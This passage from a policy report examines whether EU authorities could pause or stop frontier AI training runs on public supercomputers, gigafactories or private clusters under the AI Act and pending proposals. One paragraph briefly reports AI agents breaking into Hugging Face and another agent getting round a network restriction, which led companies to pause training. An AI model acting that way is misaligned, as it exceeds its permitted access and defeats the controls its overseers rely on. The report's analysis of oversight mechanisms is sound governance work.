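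Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the evaluation unit had only 36 staff just before the powers took effect. The regulation that governs evaluations and fines entered into force only on 10 August, according to Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The law firm CMS noted that under the draft the Commission could ask for a model's source code, its weights and access to the infrastructure that hosts it. Inspectors might therefore reach a private cluster, but only to examine the model.

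### Whether these powers reach a training run

Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release, but the Act only partly supports this. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on a model before it reaches the market, and a company that has never released a model isn't yet a provider. On this reading, the AI Office can't evaluate a model until the company releases it.

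Other provisions imply that a developer's duties start earlier. Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will pass 10²⁵ operations. Developers plan large runs well in advance, so they normally know this before training ends. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat a model's life as beginning with its main training run, so the duty to assess and reduce risks would apply during training. The guidelines don't bind the courts, though, and a developer who objected could cite Article 2(8).

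Even on the Commission's reading, the AI Office would find it easier to learn about a training run than to stop one. It can't withdraw an unreleased model. The best basis for a stop order would be the power to require measures against a serious systemic risk, because the Act doesn't specify those measures. But the AI Office would have to evaluate the partly trained model first.

The Commission's case is stronger when a company keeps training a model that is already on the market, because under the guidelines this training is part of the same model's lifecycle. The Commission may also get a pause by agreement. The AI Office can open a structured dialogue with the provider, and if the provider offers to reduce the risk, for example by stopping a training run, the Commission can make that commitment binding under Article 93(3).

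In the Milan example, a company rents 10,000 gigafactory chips and discovers after six weeks that its model helps with biological weapons. If the chips match an H100 and run at 35% utilisation, the company passed 10²⁵ operations on about the 33rd day. If it meant to sell the model in Europe, it should already have notified the Commission. The AI Office could demand information and warn that it would keep the model off the market. That is a serious threat to a company spending some EUR 66 million on the run, unless it plans to sell elsewhere or keep the model for itself. The AI Office couldn't order the gigafactory's operator to disable the account, because the operator isn't the model's provider.

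### The two sets of powers on the five tests

| Test | Union hours on AI Factory machines | Private hours at a gigafactory | A private developer under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal power | Refusal on published criteria, none of which concerns dangerous capabilities | Prior approval of sensitive foreign customers; no known power to suspend others | Information, evaluation, risk reduction, withdrawal and fines; no express power to stop training |
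| Who carries out the order | The host's administrators | The consortium's staff, sometimes with a cloud company | The developer, under threat of a fine |
| Speed | About 3–7 days for the Director, 17–21 for the Board | Possibly days, if the contract allows it | Probably months from first request to binding measure |
| Share of AI training | Probably under a tenth of the EU's AI computing | None yet; later most of each site | Every general-purpose model sold in the EU, wherever its developer trains it |
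| Can the developer go elsewhere? | Yes, with money | Yes, if another provider has enough chips | Only by giving up the EU market |

The AI Act is much stronger on the last two rows. Mistral can train without public chips, but it can't easily do without European customers. The Joint Undertaking's advantage is that it can act before a model exists and can have another organisation's administrator stop the job.

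### Pauses that no authority ordered

The best-known halts to AI training in 2026 were company decisions. OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It also held back its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In September OpenAI stopped another run after an agent got round a network restriction, the Press Trust of India reported.

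OpenAI and Anthropic needed no vote or contract clause to do this, because they decided what ran on the machines. They could also restart whenever they judged it safe. Some American lawmakers want to require developers to have a way to suspend their models in an emergency, according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Developers would still control the suspension under such a rule.

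Commercial cloud companies also have terms that usually let them suspend customers who break the rules or create a security risk. In January 2021 Amazon's cloud business gave the social network Parler about a day's notice before suspending it over violent posts, and an American judge refused to order Amazon to restore the service. American sanctions can have a similar effect. Tech Times' *EU Tech Sovereignty Laws Target Amazon, Microsoft, Google Cloud* (2026) reports that Microsoft cancelled the email account of the International Criminal Court's chief prosecutor after the Trump administration sanctioned him. Microsoft, however, has said it never stopped serving the court itself.

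A cloud company can therefore remove a customer more easily than the Joint Undertaking can. It doesn't owe the customer the hearing and the proportionate decision that EU law requires of a public body. A developer that moves from a EuroHPC machine to a commercial cloud may lose those protections, but the cloud company has a financial reason to keep it as a customer.

### The case for public computing with conditions

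Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that governments can use computing power to see who is training large models, steer resources towards some projects, and enforce rules. This is possible because large clusters are hard to hide, their owners can exclude people, officials can count the chips, and very few companies make the best ones. They also warn that careless controls could invade privacy and concentrate power, and advise governments to leave small-scale computing alone.

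*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Heim, Fist and colleagues, applies this to companies that rent out chips, which could verify their customers, keep records of large runs and cut off those who break the rules. A public provider could do the same without a new law on private clouds. Developers would accept safety duties in return for free computing hours, and those duties would apply from the first day of training, when the AI Act constrains developers least.

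EU computing time already comes with conditions, but one of them makes it harder to hold back a model. The winners of the frontier-model competition must make their models widely available, and once outsiders have downloaded a model's weights, nobody can recall them. An access rule would have to let the Joint Undertaking delay that release if the model did badly in tests.

The public share of computing power is too small to matter for Mistral, but JUPITER alone could take a start-up's model past the AI Act's threshold.

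A more serious problem is that strict conditions would drive away the developers who can pay for their own chips. A threshold in GPU hours could also miss risky models. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argued that the amount of computation is an unreliable guide to risk. The Lisbon start-up asked for 400,000 GPU hours, so a rule for projects above a million would have let its model through untested.

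### An owner whose mission is to speed up AI

The Joint Undertaking's mission is to widen the use of its computers, so anyone on its staff who tried to slow down a successful European developer would be working against its targets.

The gigafactory amendment's description of future AI models changed. In recital 3 of its *Proposal for a Council Regulation on amending Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2025), the European Commission expected the next generation of models to lead towards "Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)", with abilities "matching human capabilities". The explanatory memorandum used almost the same words and described models with hundreds of trillions of parameters, hundreds of times more than Mistral Large 4 has. The Commission did no impact assessment because it considered the amendment narrow, so it never had to weigh the risks of such models against the benefits.

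The Council of the European Union removed both phrases. Recital 3 now refers only to AI that can handle "highly complex and diverse tasks". The recitals give no reason for the change. The Council may have doubted the goal or preferred plainer language. The Council kept the next sentence, which predicts that regions able to build such models will lead in global innovation. It also made the EU's "competitiveness and sovereignty as an AI continent" one of the gigafactories' aims in Article 4.

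The change is therefore weak evidence of caution. The adopted law doesn't name human-level AI as a goal of the gigafactories, and that omission would help a lawyer defend a safety condition. Recital 2 helps a little more, because it praises the Union for "setting guardrails". But recitals only guide how a law is interpreted, and no article in the amendment gives the Joint Undertaking a duty to restrain AI.

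The Commission may be losing interest in the race to develop frontier AI. Its president, Ursula von der Leyen, said in her speech of 16 September that Europe need not develop frontier technology to gain the most value from it, according to Digital Magazin's *Cloud*. If the gigafactories turn to industrial applications, the mission conflict will ease, but they will also host fewer frontier runs that could be stopped.

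### Rule changes that would create a switch

The cheapest change would be to add a condition for access to the Union's hours on the supercomputers. Applicants for large awards, or for any project in a sensitive field such as cybersecurity, would submit a testing plan, test the model at agreed points and accept a pause of up to 14 days if a test raised serious concern. The Governing Board could adopt this with the votes of the Union and 20 states. A pause would waste little computing time, because the scheduler would give the project's chips to the next job in the queue. It would put no investor's money at risk, because the public sector has paid for the machines. The Joint Undertaking would need people who can judge the tests, and might lose some paying customers.

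A suspension clause covering every user of a gigafactory would reach much further. The framework contract would have to say what counts as a danger, who decides, and who pays if the alarm proves false. At the tender's illustrative price, suspending the Milan company for 14 days would cost the consortium:

10,000 chips × 336 hours × EUR 3 ≈ EUR 10 million

That is a tenth of what the Union will pay a medium site in phase 1, so the public side could afford to compensate the consortium for an occasional mistake. The effect on lenders might cost more. If a consortium borrowed EUR 888 million for its equipment and building, and the clause raised the interest rate by one percentage point, it would pay almost EUR 9 million more in interest a year, or EUR 44 million over five years with no repayments. A narrow clause with guaranteed compensation would probably add much less than a full point, and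 a vague one could deter lenders altogether.

If the Joint Undertaking added a suspension clause now, it would also almost certainly have to postpone the deadlines again, because bidders have calculated their offers on the existing contract. Phase 2 may be a better time, because the public side could then make the clause a condition of the extra money, but this would leave the first years uncovered.

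The EU would have to change the AI Act to reach Mistral's own data centres. The amended Act would need to let the Commission order a developer to suspend training before release, and require the data centre to carry out the order. Of the three changes, only this one would cover private clusters. The Commission would have to propose it, and Parliament and the Council would have to agree. It would treat gigafactories and private sites alike, so it wouldn't put the public programme at a disadvantage within the EU, but developers could still move their training abroad.

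Any estimate of how much investment would leave is a guess, partly because the total is uncertain. Mayer Brown's *The Proposed EU Technological Sovereignty Package And European Innovation Act* (2026) puts public and private funds together at EUR 20 billion, well below the Commission's headline figure.

### Whether any pending proposal contains one

The main candidate is the European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act*, proposed on 3 June 2026. Article 8 would let the Commission recognise "frontier AI priority projects" in which at least three member states pool computing time. Article 9 would then oblige the Union and the states to give these projects enough computing power, within the limits of what is available. The Union would have to at least match the states' contribution, as far as its share of EuroHPC time allowed.

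Neither article sets a safety condition. Together they would make withholding harder, because the Union would have a duty to supply the projects most likely to train very capable models. The Commission could still decline to recognise a project, but Article 8 doesn't provide for withdrawing recognition later. Article 14 does allow withdrawal for a different category, strategic data centre projects, if they stop meeting the criteria or their application contained incorrect information. Such a data centre would lose its privileges under the Act but could keep running.

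Under recital 35, the Joint Undertaking should adapt its access policy to the priority projects without disturbing ongoing operations or the rights of projects that already have computing time. This protects existing awards, which is roughly the opposite of what a suspension clause would do. The proposal mentions safety in recital 16, which links European frontier AI to the Union's values and safety standards, and in recital 21, which calls for better ways to test AI agents for unintended behaviour. But the Commission's article-by-article summary of the proposal describes no power to suspend an AI developer's computing.

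The lawmakers are worried about shutdowns from abroad. In June, Tech Times reported, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, spoke of preventing outsiders from holding a "kill switch" over essential European services. According to Digital Magazin, the second of the proposal's four sovereignty levels for cloud services is meant to prevent non-EU states from shutting services down remotely. Matheson's *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act* (2026) quotes Reinier van Lanschot, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, warning in November that Europe's critical systems run on technology that "someone else can switch … off".

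Parliament's draft report would extend the sovereignty checks to private operators in critical sectors and centralise interpretation of the rules, according to techUK's *European Parliament CADA Draft Report Launched by Rapporteurs*. The amendments cover who controls cloud services but not what developers train on them. Parliament and the Council still have to negotiate, and the target for adoption is late 2027, according to Mondaq's *European Commission’s Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers*.

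The next EuroHPC regulation is at an earlier stage. According to ERA-LEARN's *Council agrees on partial position on Horizon Europe 2028-2034*, the Council agreed in June to keep European partnerships, which include joint undertakings, in the EU's 2028–2034 research programme, with clearer rules for running them and phasing them out. In July the Commission was still collecting views on the legal basis for the next joint undertakings. CSC, the Finnish host, argued in its contribution, *Strengthening EuroHPC for Digital Leadership* (2026), for closer integration of computing, data and AI. There was not yet a draft to check for a suspension clause. The new regulation would be the natural place to make safety part of the mission, and a refusal on safety grounds would then no longer have to rest on an access rule alone.
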